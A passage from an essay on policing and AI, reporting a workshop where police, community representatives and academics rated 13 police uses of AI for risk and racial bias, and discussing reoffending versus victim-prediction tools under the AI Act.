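Jorgensen and colleagues held a workshop that gives some idea of what a public review might conclude. Fifteen members of the police, 11 community representatives and four academics worked in six mixed groups to rate 13 police uses of AI as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable, with a focus on racial bias.

Predicting whether an individual will reoffend got the worst ratings. Four groups rated it unacceptable, and the other two didn't rate it. Participants objected more to the idea itself than to how forces carry it out. On one worksheet they wrote that "bias issues are still baked into this", and on another they asked whether such a prediction would prevent any reoffending. The groups weren't hostile to AI in general. Only three of the 13 uses had an average rating worse than medium, and the groups that rated crime hot-spot maps all chose medium.

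These results don't show what the British public thinks. Jorgensen and colleagues recruited mainly through a police programme on racial disparities, so people who refuse to work with the police were absent. All the groups also discussed the uses in the same order, which may have affected later ratings.

Participants disagreed more about tools that predict who will become a victim, such as VioGén and DASH. Two groups found this use unacceptable and three rated it medium, partly because a program could serve as a "second voice" beside the officer's. They wanted the officer to remain accountable and feared that a tool would repeat the stereotype that Black women are less vulnerable.

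In domestic abuse, though, predicting who will offend is almost the same as predicting who will become a victim. A high risk that Hale's partner will be attacked is mostly a high risk that Hale will attack her. The AI Act also distinguishes between the two, since its ban covers predictions of offending but not of becoming a victim. The distinction makes more sense if it is about what police do next, which may be to watch Hale or to protect his partner. Participants similarly suggested asking what would help offenders avoid reoffending, such as housing, work or rehabilitation, rather than who will reoffend.
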